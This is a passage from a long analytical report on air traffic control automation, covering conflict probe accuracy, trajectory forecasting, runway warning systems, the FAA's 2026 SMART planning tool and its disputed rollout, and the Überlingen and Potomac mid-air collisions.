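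FAA engineers later tested the probe in ERAM by replaying recorded traffic with the flights' times shifted, so that aircraft that had never met came close to each other. Paglione, Oaks and Ryan, in *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe*, argue that the FAA should repeat such tests after every software change, because controllers will lose confidence in a probe that gets worse. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, analysed the results for about 17,000 close encounters in Washington's airspace and 11,000 in Chicago's.

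| Measure | Washington, baseline | Washington, best adjusted | Chicago, baseline | Chicago, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts flagged in time | 92% | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| Harmless encounters flagged | 8% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| Alerts that were valid | 11% | 20% | 12% | 25% |

About 90% of alerts were false before the adjustments, and about 75–80% afterwards. Most alerts can be false even when the probe is right about most pairs of aircraft, because conflicts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 close encounters are conflicts. A probe that flags 92% of the conflicts and 8% of the other encounters would give about 9 valid alerts and 79 false ones.

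The adjusted figures make the probe look a little better than it is. For Washington, Rein and colleagues chose the best result from 30 test runs separately for each measure, so there may be no single setting that achieves all three. For Chicago, the adjustment left out encounters in which a flight was well off its route. That is reasonable for judging normal performance, but those flights are also the ones most likely to surprise a controller.

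Rein and colleagues then combined 12 earlier experiments to estimate how accurate such a tool has to be to help people. They estimated that automation improves results when it is right at least 65% of the time, though the true threshold could be anywhere from 39% to 72%. In the Washington tests, ERAM's probe scored up to 96% if the researchers counted every harmless pair of flights it correctly ignored, and at most 19% if they counted none, so whether it passed depended on which pairs they counted. The 65% threshold is weak guidance anyway, because only one of the 12 experiments involved air traffic control.

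False alerts take up controllers' attention, and controllers who see too many of them may start to ignore alerts. If software issued its own instructions, false alerts would instead cause unnecessary turns and use extra fuel. A missed conflict is dangerous in both cases.

### Effects on capacity and workload

In early field tests in Indianapolis, teams using URET gave pilots fewer instructions to change course, and no aircraft lost separation, according to the National Research Council. Controllers without a probe tend to be cautious and separate aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. URET showed that many such pairs were safe. A less expected benefit was that controllers could handle pilots' requests for a different route more efficiently, because they could quickly check the new route for conflicts.

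NATS credits iFACTS with raising capacity by 15% on average in its first full year, and by up to 40% in some sectors, without extra controllers or new routes. Average delay attributable to NATS fell to 1.4 seconds per flight in 2012, the lowest since records began in the mid-1990s. These figures are the company's own, and they reflect more than the probe's effect, because FlightGlobal reported that Swanwick planned to switch from paper to electronic strips at the same time. The United States couldn't expect a similar gain to relieve its shortage of controllers, since its en route controllers already have a probe.

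American controllers may still be getting less from their conflict probe than they could. A busy en route sector often has two controllers, one who watches the radar and talks to the pilots and an associate who plans ahead. The FAA put the probe's warnings on the associate's screen. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight controllers each handle a simulated Indianapolis sector alone, with the warnings either on the associate's screen only or on the radar screen as well. The controllers used the probe only when its warnings were on the radar screen, and they then took less than half as long on average to correct a poor altitude instruction.

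An improved version of the software, which used smaller boxes for the near future and larger ones further ahead, produced fewer nuisance alerts by the controllers' estimate. Measurements of blood flow in the controllers' brains suggested that it also reduced their workload. However, observers noticed that with warnings on the radar screen, controllers seemed less aware of the traffic because they were reacting to alerts instead of finding conflicts themselves.

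The experiment is weak evidence at most, because setup errors left only six of each controller's 12 runs usable and all eight controllers belonged to a national team of ERAM users, who may be keener on such tools than their colleagues. An older European trial gave a more mixed result. In late 1995, 32 controllers in Britain tried planning tools that displayed conflicts as coloured zones and let them drag a flight's path clear. The tools spread the work more evenly between a sector's two controllers, but the pair's total workload rose.

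### What a probe has no data on

A probe's forecast depends on the information it receives. The most common gap is an instruction that a controller gives by radio but does not type in. If the instruction is to turn, the software keeps projecting the old route until radar shows the turn. Rozen found that the amount of information controllers entered affected the measured accuracy of URET. iFACTS also relies on controllers to enter their instructions, but it warns them when an aircraft departs from the latest instruction on its electronic strip. The warning catches both pilots who misheard and controllers who forgot to make an entry.

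Some aircraft have no usable forecast. URET computes trajectories only for flights with a flight plan in the system, which leaves out many light aircraft flying under visual rules. Military aircraft in training areas turn and climb in ways that no plan describes. An aircraft with its transponder switched off, like American Airlines Flight 77 on 11 September, may not appear on the controller's screen.

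A probe can also lack information about what a pilot intends to do. The National Research Council noted that URET did not account for changes already programmed into an aircraft's flight computer, and that planning tools may not have information about hazards such as weather. If a thunderstorm lies across a route, a controller expects the pilot to ask for a way round it, but the probe projects the flight straight through the storm.

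Better data links could close several of these gaps. A text message that gives a pilot an instruction can also update the forecast, and an aircraft can transmit its programmed route to the ground. But a data link can't transmit a manoeuvre that nobody has decided on yet. When Flight 1549 lost its engines, any forecast of a climb towards Charlotte became wrong, and a probe could only have started again from the new radar positions.

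Conflict alert, the last-minute warning, is less exposed to this problem because it uses so little information. It projects the aircraft's current speed and heading in a straight line for two or three minutes. This works badly when an aircraft is about to turn, because the forecast can warn about aircraft whose routes are about to diverge and miss aircraft whose routes are about to converge. At 480 knots, an aircraft that turns by 30 degrees is about 8 miles from its straight-line position after two minutes and more than 80 miles from it after twenty, so a straight-line forecast would be useless at the range of a conflict probe.

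Unlike a conflict probe, conflict alert does not depend on a correct flight plan or on controllers carefully typing in changes. When a pilot turns the wrong way, it responds to the aircraft's actual movement within a few radar updates. The two tools fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to have both. However, they share the radar and the computers, so a failure in either could disable both tools at once.

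### Forecasts that include their own uncertainty

Climbs and descents are the hardest flights to predict. BADA, the performance model that many forecasting tools use, computes the rate of climb roughly as

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × a factor for how much energy goes into speeding up.

The controller's computer has no data on the aircraft's weight or the engine settings its crew has chosen. If it predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft is 10% heavier than assumed, then, all else being equal, the aircraft will be about 900 feet lower than predicted after five minutes, an error nearly as large as the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation.

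In *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, describe a way to correct for this during the flight. They fitted simple equations to tens of thousands of climbs and descents recorded over Britain in September 2019. For a new flight, the software starts with up to 400 of these past flights by the same type of aircraft. At each radar update, every six seconds, it gives more weight to the past flights that match the aircraft's behaviour and less to the others. The weighted average of these flights is the forecast, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

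The new method was tested on six days of traffic that had not been used to develop it, by predicting when each aircraft would reach its new height. A BADA forecast made once at the start was wrong by an average of 96 seconds for climbs and 112 for descents. Restarting BADA from the latest radar height cut the errors to 13 and 10 seconds, and the new method cut them to 5 and 7. The comparison with restarted BADA is fairer, because a forecast made near the end of a climb is easy to get right.

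The gains were smallest for uncommon aircraft. The software learned from 16,476 descents by the Boeing 737-800, but only 94 by the Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop. For the PC-12, a much simpler method that assumed a constant rate of descent had an average error of 6.5 seconds, against 10.3 for the learned method. Scarce data was probably not the only reason, since turboprops often descend at a constant rate. Still, rare cases are a problem even in routine flying, because software that learns from past flights is weakest on the aircraft types with the least data.

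Other recent work also predicts a range of possible paths instead of a single line. The learned model in *FlowATC* (2026) generates 20 possible paths for each aircraft. They stay close together on a straight en route segment but fan out before a turn towards an airport, because the model cannot predict exactly when the turn will come. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a predictor trained on recorded flights in the airspace where it will be used, whereas BADA is based on reference figures for each aircraft type. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) uses that predictor to draw a cone around each aircraft's likely climb or descent, then uses the cones to identify the pairs of aircraft a controller has to think about.

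A probe built on such forecasts could warn when the probability of a conflict passed some level, say 10%, instead of applying one distance to every pair. It would warn early about steady flights and wait for more data about uncertain ones. URET's boxes and delayed warnings already do this crudely. But a 10% rule is only useful if pairs with a stated probability of 10% conflict about one time in ten. Pepper and colleagues measured how accurate their average forecast was but left checking its uncertainty range for later work. NATS is working with European partners in the 4D Skyways project to make the conflict predictions on controllers' screens more accurate.

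### Runways

Conflicts on a runway develop too quickly for a 20-minute forecast. A jet landing at 130 knots covers its last mile in about 28 seconds, and a vehicle can drive onto the runway in a few seconds. Airport tools therefore mostly show controllers where everything is and warn them only shortly before a conflict. The danger is an incursion, when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission or by mistake. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the most serious incursions in the United States rose by 44% in 2025, although the total fell slightly.

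Thirty-five large American airports have ASDE-X, a system that combines radar with signals from transponders on aircraft and vehicles and can warn the tower of a likely collision. The FAA is installing a simpler system at 220 towers that have no such equipment. This system, the Surface Awareness Initiative, displays the positions that aircraft and vehicles broadcast. It was working at 100 towers by 2 September 2026, and the FAA planned to add 44 more by the end of the year, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026). More than 260 facilities also have a tool that checks whether an arriving aircraft has lined up with the right runway.

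A collision at LaGuardia on 22 March 2026 showed how these systems can fail. Seven emergency vehicles were responding to reports of fumes on a United Airlines aircraft. A controller cleared one of them, a fire truck, to cross a runway where an Air Canada Express jet was about to land. The jet hit the truck, and both pilots died. LaGuardia has ASDE-X, but it gave no warning because the vehicles had no transponders. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by The Daily Beast, the system could not "uniquely identify each of the seven responding vehicles" or reliably work out where they were. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy had earlier said the vehicles were so close together that their radar tracks kept merging and separating (Michigan Public, 2026).

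The controller noticed the danger and, nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended, told the truck to stop. A firefighter in the truck heard the first warning but did not know whom it was for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The truck also drove past red warning lights at the edge of the runway. Fortune (2026) reports that LaGuardia has since put transponders on its emergency vehicles.

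People made the mistakes that led to the crash, and software that worked as intended might have prevented it. But the software failed because several emergency vehicles were moving in a group, as they do in an emergency. Tests on ordinary days would rarely have included that situation. The FAA's newer system also depends on transmitters, so a truck without one would not appear on the controller's display.

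Warning the pilots directly would avoid the delay of passing the message through the tower. Honeywell Aerospace and the city of Phoenix plan to test such a system, called SURF-A, at three airports (Daleo, 2026, *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*). It sounds an alarm in the cockpit and displays a warning when the aircraft is on course to hit something on the runway.

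Aimee, the camera system that NATS is testing at Heathrow, does not need transmitters on vehicles. Its cameras cover the whole airfield at once, whereas a controller must look from one aircraft to the next. Cameras might well have told seven fire engines apart at LaGuardia, though nobody has tested that. Scientific American reports that Aimee has also helped to manage ground traffic in tests at Singapore's Changi Airport. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot who teaches at the Florida Institute of Technology, warned the magazine that people who depend on automation become less vigilant.

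Aimee also transcribes what pilots say on the radio. If the transcripts are reliable, software could compare a pilot's reply with the controller's instruction and the aircraft's movements. Forecasts would then no longer depend on controllers remembering to type in their instructions.

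## SMART: the planning tool the United States introduced in 2026

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the FAA's newest tool, is for flow management. It forecasts where too many flights will need the same airport or airspace at once, and suggests changes to their departure times and routes. It works hours or days ahead, mostly on flights that have not left the gate, whereas conflict probes and runway warnings deal with aircraft that are already moving. The FAA started using SMART around Washington in September 2026 and extended it to the whole country seven weeks later, while members of Congress were still asking how the agency had tested it.

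### Planning before take-off

Traffic managers already delay or reroute flights when they expect more than an airport or sector can handle, but their weather, airport capacity and other data sit in separate systems, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Staff often work across several screens and spreadsheets, and airlines plan with different data. As a result, a clash may become apparent only when the flights are taxiing or airborne, according to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

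SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It forecasts demand and capacity, updates the forecast through the day, and recommends changes. The problems it finds, called "conflicts" in the fact sheet, are clashes in the schedule, not pairs of aircraft about to lose separation.

An example with invented numbers shows how such planning can reduce delays. Ten flights are due at an airport at 9:00, and its runway can take one landing every two minutes. The last flight waits 18 minutes, and the ten flights wait a total of 90 minutes. If planners move five flights two to ten minutes earlier and four flights two to eight minutes later, one lands every two minutes from 8:50 to 9:08 and none waits. This works only because the runway was idle before 9:00. An airport that is full all morning has no empty slots to move flights into.

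Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described shifts of this size, made as much as 45 days ahead, in an interview for CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. Officials have also talked of predicting conditions six months ahead, according to Daleo in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm at either range, so the tool can only work from timetables and typical conditions that far ahead. For the launch, the FAA spoke of changes hours or days in advance, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*.

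### From the software to the local facility

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where managers decide whether to act on them. On the National Research Council's ten-level scale, this is about level 4, where the computer suggests an action and people do the rest.

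Controllers still separate the aircraft, and SMART sends no instructions to pilots. If the plan works, controllers notice a steadier stream of traffic. The FAA states that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, and it has ruled the tool out as a cause of the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

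It is less clear who may reject the tool's recommendations. *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that controllers can follow or ignore them, but the FAA says the choice belongs to local managers. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether the FAA recorded such overrides. Days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

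### The contract and the rollout

The Air Current reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford personally drove the project and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed for it. On 22 June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence an $875 million, 12-year contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), a larger system that will become the Command Center's main technical system. SMART is an addition to FMDS. In April CBS News reported that the AI software could cost $6 billion to $10 billion, so the contract probably covers only part of what the department then had in mind.

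Broderick reports in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* that the FAA first planned to begin in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, then expand as it validated the process. But limited use began on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the FAA announced the extension to all 22 en route centres (21 by some counts) on 10 November, 50 days after limited use began. Willis gives 2028 as the target for nationwide use.

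An advisory tool is easier to withdraw than one that gives orders, which may have made the FAA comfortable with moving early. But if the 90 days were meant to inform the decision on whether to expand, the agency made that decision 40 days before they ended.

### What the 180 flights measure

The FAA released its first results when it announced the expansion. Pope reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington over 50 days, or between three and four a day. On average, each rerouted flight was 10 minutes quicker and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The total savings were 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. Reagan National alone handles some 24 million passengers a year, which is about 650 flights a day at roughly 100 passengers per flight, so the tool changed the routes of well under 1% of the traffic in the area.

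The averages cover only flights that somebody chose to reroute, which are the ones where a saving looked likely. Several things are missing:

- **What the 10 minutes are measured against.** If the comparison is with the route in the original flight plan, some of the saving would have happened anyway, because traffic managers and airline dispatchers rerouted flights before SMART existed.
- **The other flights.** Moving one aircraft into a quieter stream can slow the aircraft already in it, and the FAA's figure leaves them out.
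- **The recommendations that went wrong or that managers refused.** An average over successes would look good even for a mediocre tool.

The FAA could easily run a fair test by having the software produce recommendations for every suitable flight and having the specialists send on a random half of them. The difference in delay and fuel use between the two halves, counted over all the traffic in the area, would be the tool's effect. The FAA could also run SMART for some weeks as a shadow trial, logging its recommendations without sending them, and check the forecasts against what happened.

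Time and fuel savings would measure efficiency rather than safety, and an aircraft can save both on a route that gives a controller more work. The sample of 180 flights is also far too small to measure safety. Even if none of them had a safety problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 180, or one flight in 60, by the usual statistical rule for 95% confidence. Evidence on safety would have to come from other measures taken with and without the tool, such as how often sectors received more aircraft than they could handle, how often aircraft lost separation, and how hard controllers were working.

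Alaska Airlines has a longer record with Flyways, the same company's product for airlines, which it has used since 2021. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports the airline's claim that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. Even at 10,000 hours, that is only 100 gallons an hour, about a fifth of the rate in the FAA's results, so the hours may be a total for several years. Spread over Alaska's roughly 1,500 daily flights, a million gallons a year is less than 2 gallons per flight. That may still be worthwhile, but it is far below 80 gallons per flight, mostly because it averages over every flight instead of only the flights that were changed.

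### Supporters and critics

Duffy rejected replacing controllers with AI in April, telling CBS News, "The answer to that is hell no." In October he called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace, as Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026). This is one administration's policy and doesn't limit what a later one may buy. Bedford's case is about efficiency. He argues that American airspace is safe because controllers keep aircraft apart at every stage, but badly organised because no FAA facility has the whole national picture in one place.

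On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for its suspension. He said he had learned that controllers had no part in its design and no training before it arrived (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). According to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026), a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries. But a week later he joined the request for a pause.

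That letter of 9 October is the most detailed criticism. Its signatories had seen no safety evaluation, and asked how SMART performed in severe weather, with poor data and during outages. They pointed to research showing that people rely too heavily on automated advice, especially when overworked. They also cited a White House budget office memorandum that classifies AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact and therefore requires testing beforehand, an independent review and training for operators. Whether the memorandum covers SMART depends on whether a planning tool counts as part of traffic control. The FAA insists that the tool only advises, and could use that as a reason to skip the review.

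Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to examine the tool. They feared, among other things, that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. Hallucination is a fault of language models, which can produce fluent statements with no basis. Forecasting software usually fails by predicting the wrong number, such as 40 landings an hour when the airport manages 28. Which fault matters here depends on the kind of models SMART uses, and the FAA was asked about this in the letter of 9 October.

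The lawmakers' letter asked whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and whether it had met its duty to give notice under labour agreements. The lawmakers also wrote that several sources had told them front-line staff heard of the launch only days before, or not at all. These accounts are second-hand, and they concern how the FAA introduced the tool more than how well it works. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that other critics complain the tool does little about air traffic control's larger problems. That criticism is fair as far as the controller shortage goes, though better planning could smooth peaks in traffic.

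The FAA's November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, as Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote again, asking what data the FAA had used to validate the system, what would happen in an outage, and whether managers had retaliated against employees who raised concerns. They requested answers by 30 November. The agency declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

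The airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, welcomed the contract in June, but in September airline officials told Politico that the tool was not ready to transform flight operations immediately. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, calls the technology commercially proven, and Delta, United and Alaska use it. Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round when they saw results, according to the airline's head of network operations. Their experience is only partly relevant to the FAA, because a dispatcher looks for the best route for one airline's flights, while the FAA has to divide scarce runway slots among competing airlines, some of which are customers of the company that wrote the software.

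### How a rare situation reaches a planning tool

SMART does not need the reason for a closure. A stranded aircraft, a flooded taxiway and smoke in the control tower all reduce the number of landings an hour for a period, so it does not have to treat many rare situations separately. But a person or a sensor has to enter the change into one of the 200 data streams, and somebody has to estimate how long it will last. For thunderstorms, that estimate can draw on decades of records. When a digger cut the power to New York's approach control, nobody had any basis for estimating when it would return, and software with more data could not have estimated it either.

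The ten flights from the earlier example show the effect of a wrong estimate. They are now due at two-minute intervals from 8:50, and bad weather may halve the landing rate to one every four minutes.

| Landing rate the planners expect | Actual landing rate | Total delay | Where the flights wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | One every 2 minutes | None | – |
| One every 4 minutes | One every 4 minutes | 90 minutes | On the ground, before departure |
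| One every 4 minutes | One every 2 minutes | 90 minutes, all needless | On the ground, before departure |
| One every 2 minutes | One every 4 minutes | 90 minutes | In the air |

A correct forecast of bad weather moves the waiting to the ground, where it burns little fuel and gives controllers no extra work, but it doesn't shorten the delay. A false alarm wastes 90 minutes and endangers nobody. The worst case is bad weather that nobody predicted, because aircraft then have to circle or slow down in airspace already made difficult by the weather. Short notice has the same effect even when the forecast is right, since planners can't hold a flight that has already taken off. If a runway closes with an hour's warning, flights longer than an hour that are due to land at that time are already in the air.

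Even then, the first effect is delay. Managers can stop further departures, controllers can hold aircraft or decline to accept more from the next sector, and crews can divert before fuel runs low. All of this happens before two aircraft come too close, and controllers keep aircraft separated throughout. A bad plan can still make an accident more likely by overloading those controllers, so the number of aircraft per sector would be a better measure to watch than gallons of fuel saved.

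When airlines and the FAA plan from the same forecast, an error in it reaches all of them at once. Planning from different data makes their plans clash, but they also make different mistakes, and one may catch the other's. For now SMART runs alongside the older systems, so traffic managers could go back to their spreadsheets if it failed. That will be harder once FMDS is the Command Center's main system and fewer of the staff have ever planned for storms without it.

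## Two collisions that warning systems did not prevent: Überlingen 2002 and Washington 2025

A bad flow-management forecast mostly causes delays, because controllers still keep the aircraft apart. Conflict alert and TCAS are for occasions when controllers have not kept them apart and a collision may be less than a minute away. Both systems detected the danger before two collisions. The first, over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killed 71 people. The second, beside Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killed 67. Investigators timed both to the second, so it is possible to trace what happened to each warning.

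### Überlingen: one controller at two workstations

A Tupolev 154 of Russia's Bashkirian Airlines was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on a clear night, and their paths crossed at right angles in German airspace managed by controllers in Zurich. The official German account, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), draws on cockpit recordings, radar data and data from the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

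Two controllers were on duty in Zurich. When traffic thinned out at night, one of them usually went to rest until morning, which managers had tolerated for years. That night the second controller left at about 21:15 (times here are UTC, two hours behind local time). The controller who stayed had an assistant, but she was not qualified to direct aircraft.

Technicians had meanwhile started work on reorganising the centre's sectors. For this work they cut the link between the controllers' screens and the main radar computer, which removed the flashing conflict alert. At 21:23 they also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A memorandum listed the affected systems but omitted the telephones, and it didn't state that the visual alert would disappear. Both controllers later said they had not known about the written instructions.

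Then the controller had to guide a delayed Airbus to Friedrichshafen, a small airport on Lake Constance. He did this from a second workstation on a different radio frequency, rolling his chair between the two. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system was faulty.

| Time | Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 2 min 8 s | A conflict alert goes off at the Karlsruhe control centre, whose staff then call Zurich 11 times without getting through |
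| 21:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 s | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 s | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 s | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich; nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
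| 21:35:19 | 13 s | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending because of TCAS; the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | 8 s | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The missing visual alert probably mattered most. It normally appears 120 seconds before two aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles. According to TCAS data, the aircraft reached that distance at about 21:34:59, so the alert would have appeared at about 21:33, two and a half minutes before the collision. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute loses 1,000 feet in 40 seconds. The audible alert goes off only once aircraft are within 6.5 miles, so it sounded when it should have, but far too late to be the only warning.

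When the controller noticed the conflict, the aircraft were about 8.5 miles apart and closing by a mile every five seconds. The minimum separation was 7 miles instead of the usual 5 because the radar system was running in a reduced mode. The aircraft were 7 miles apart at about the time he finished speaking.

Karlsruhe's controllers had their warning much earlier but could not pass it on. The main telephone lines in Zurich began working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told the controller there, and he did not answer the three calls that Karlsruhe then got through. Karlsruhe's staff could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. They did not consider this because the rules required them to agree any such step with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency,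 and a broadcast might have given the pilots yet another instruction to weigh up.

A second controller at the next workstation would have been a simpler safeguard. Zurich normally had one controller plan ahead and tell the other when two flights would come too close. The paper strips for both flights were available about 20 minutes in advance and showed both at 36,000 feet, but they did not list the point where the routes crossed. Somebody had to compare them, and the only controller in the room was busy with the Airbus. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

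### Two commands seven seconds apart

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seven seconds later they received a TCAS instruction to climb. "It says climb," said the copilot. The captain in charge answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose pilots were following TCAS correctly. For most of the last half-minute, the two aircraft descended at similar rates.

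The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, found in simulations that the first TCAS instructions would have kept them safely apart. If both crews had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have crossed about 1,100 feet below it, judging by the height it had actually reached.

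The rules at the time did not clearly say whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but it also described TCAS as an aid and left the choice of action to the captain's judgement. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow TCAS but called it a backup to air traffic control. One passage of the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but another ranked obeying controllers among the most important means of avoiding a collision and treated TCAS as an addition. European regulators had published clearer guidance in 1998, which said that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

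The Tupolev crew's lack of simulator practice with TCAS made the problem worse. Their airline had no simulator with TCAS, so they had studied the theory and practised on the ground in a parked aircraft. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

ICAO has since made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. TCAS is the better choice at close range because the units on the two aircraft have already coordinated with each other, while the controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. Zurich's radar screens were refreshing every 12 seconds, and the controller's last message put the Boeing on the Tupolev's right when it was approaching from the left.

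The rule works only if the controller also stops directing the aircraft. Controllers already had to do this once a crew had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the Tupolev's crew made no such report and the controller didn't hear the Boeing's. TCAS could send its instructions to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

TCAS also had a weakness. It kept giving the Tupolev the same instruction while the Tupolev did the opposite. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified system reversed its instructions partway through the encounter, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's pilots had reacted.

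### Washington: 26 seconds from alert to collision

The Washington collision was the deadliest American air accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). An American Airlines regional jet with 64 people aboard was arriving from Wichita. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac to test one pilot's skills with night vision goggles. The NTSB's final report is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

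One controller in the airport's tower was directing the airliners and the helicopters on separate frequencies. All the pilots could hear him, but the airliner's crew and the helicopter's crew couldn't hear each other. He needed gaps between landings to let waiting aircraft take off, so he asked the airliner to circle to runway 33 instead. That took it across Route 4, a published helicopter route along the river.

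| Time | Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:46:02 | 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet, 6.5 miles away; the instructor pilot reports it in sight |
| 20:47:33 | 26 s | The conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20:47:39 | 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight; at about this time TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in the jet |
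| 20:47:42 | 17 s | He tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot's radio switch blocks the words |
| 20:47:44 | 15 s | The instructor pilot says again that he has the traffic in sight, and the controller accepts this |
| 20:47:58 | 1 s | The jet's pilots pull up |
| 20:47:59 | 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet |

The controller and the helicopter were using visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it and the usual minimum distances no longer apply. Otherwise, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Visual separation was the main way controllers at Reagan National kept helicopters and airliners apart in good weather, because applying the usual minimums would often have meant holding helicopters or making airliners go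 around for another landing attempt.

Visual separation depended on the pilot looking at the right aircraft. When the instructor pilot first reported the jet in sight, it was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark, among city lights. The word "circling" had not come through clearly on his radio, so he probably expected the jet to land on the main runway and stay out of his way. The NTSB thinks he may have answered out of habit. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it.

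The route left almost no margin for such a mistake. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching runway 33. The Black Hawk was higher than that and farther out over the river. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood how large an altimeter error could be and still be within tolerance.

TCAS could not instruct the jet's crew to climb because it does not give such instructions close to the ground, where they could be dangerous. Researchers simulated the accident with ACAS X, the successor to TCAS that Lincoln Laboratory has been testing. With the current height limits, the crew would have had their first warning about eight seconds earlier, but still no instruction. When the simulations allowed instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

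### The warnings in the data

Helicopters and airliners had been passing close to each other near the airport for years.

| Source | What it recorded | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' safety reports, 2020–24 | Close calls with helicopters | About 18 a year |
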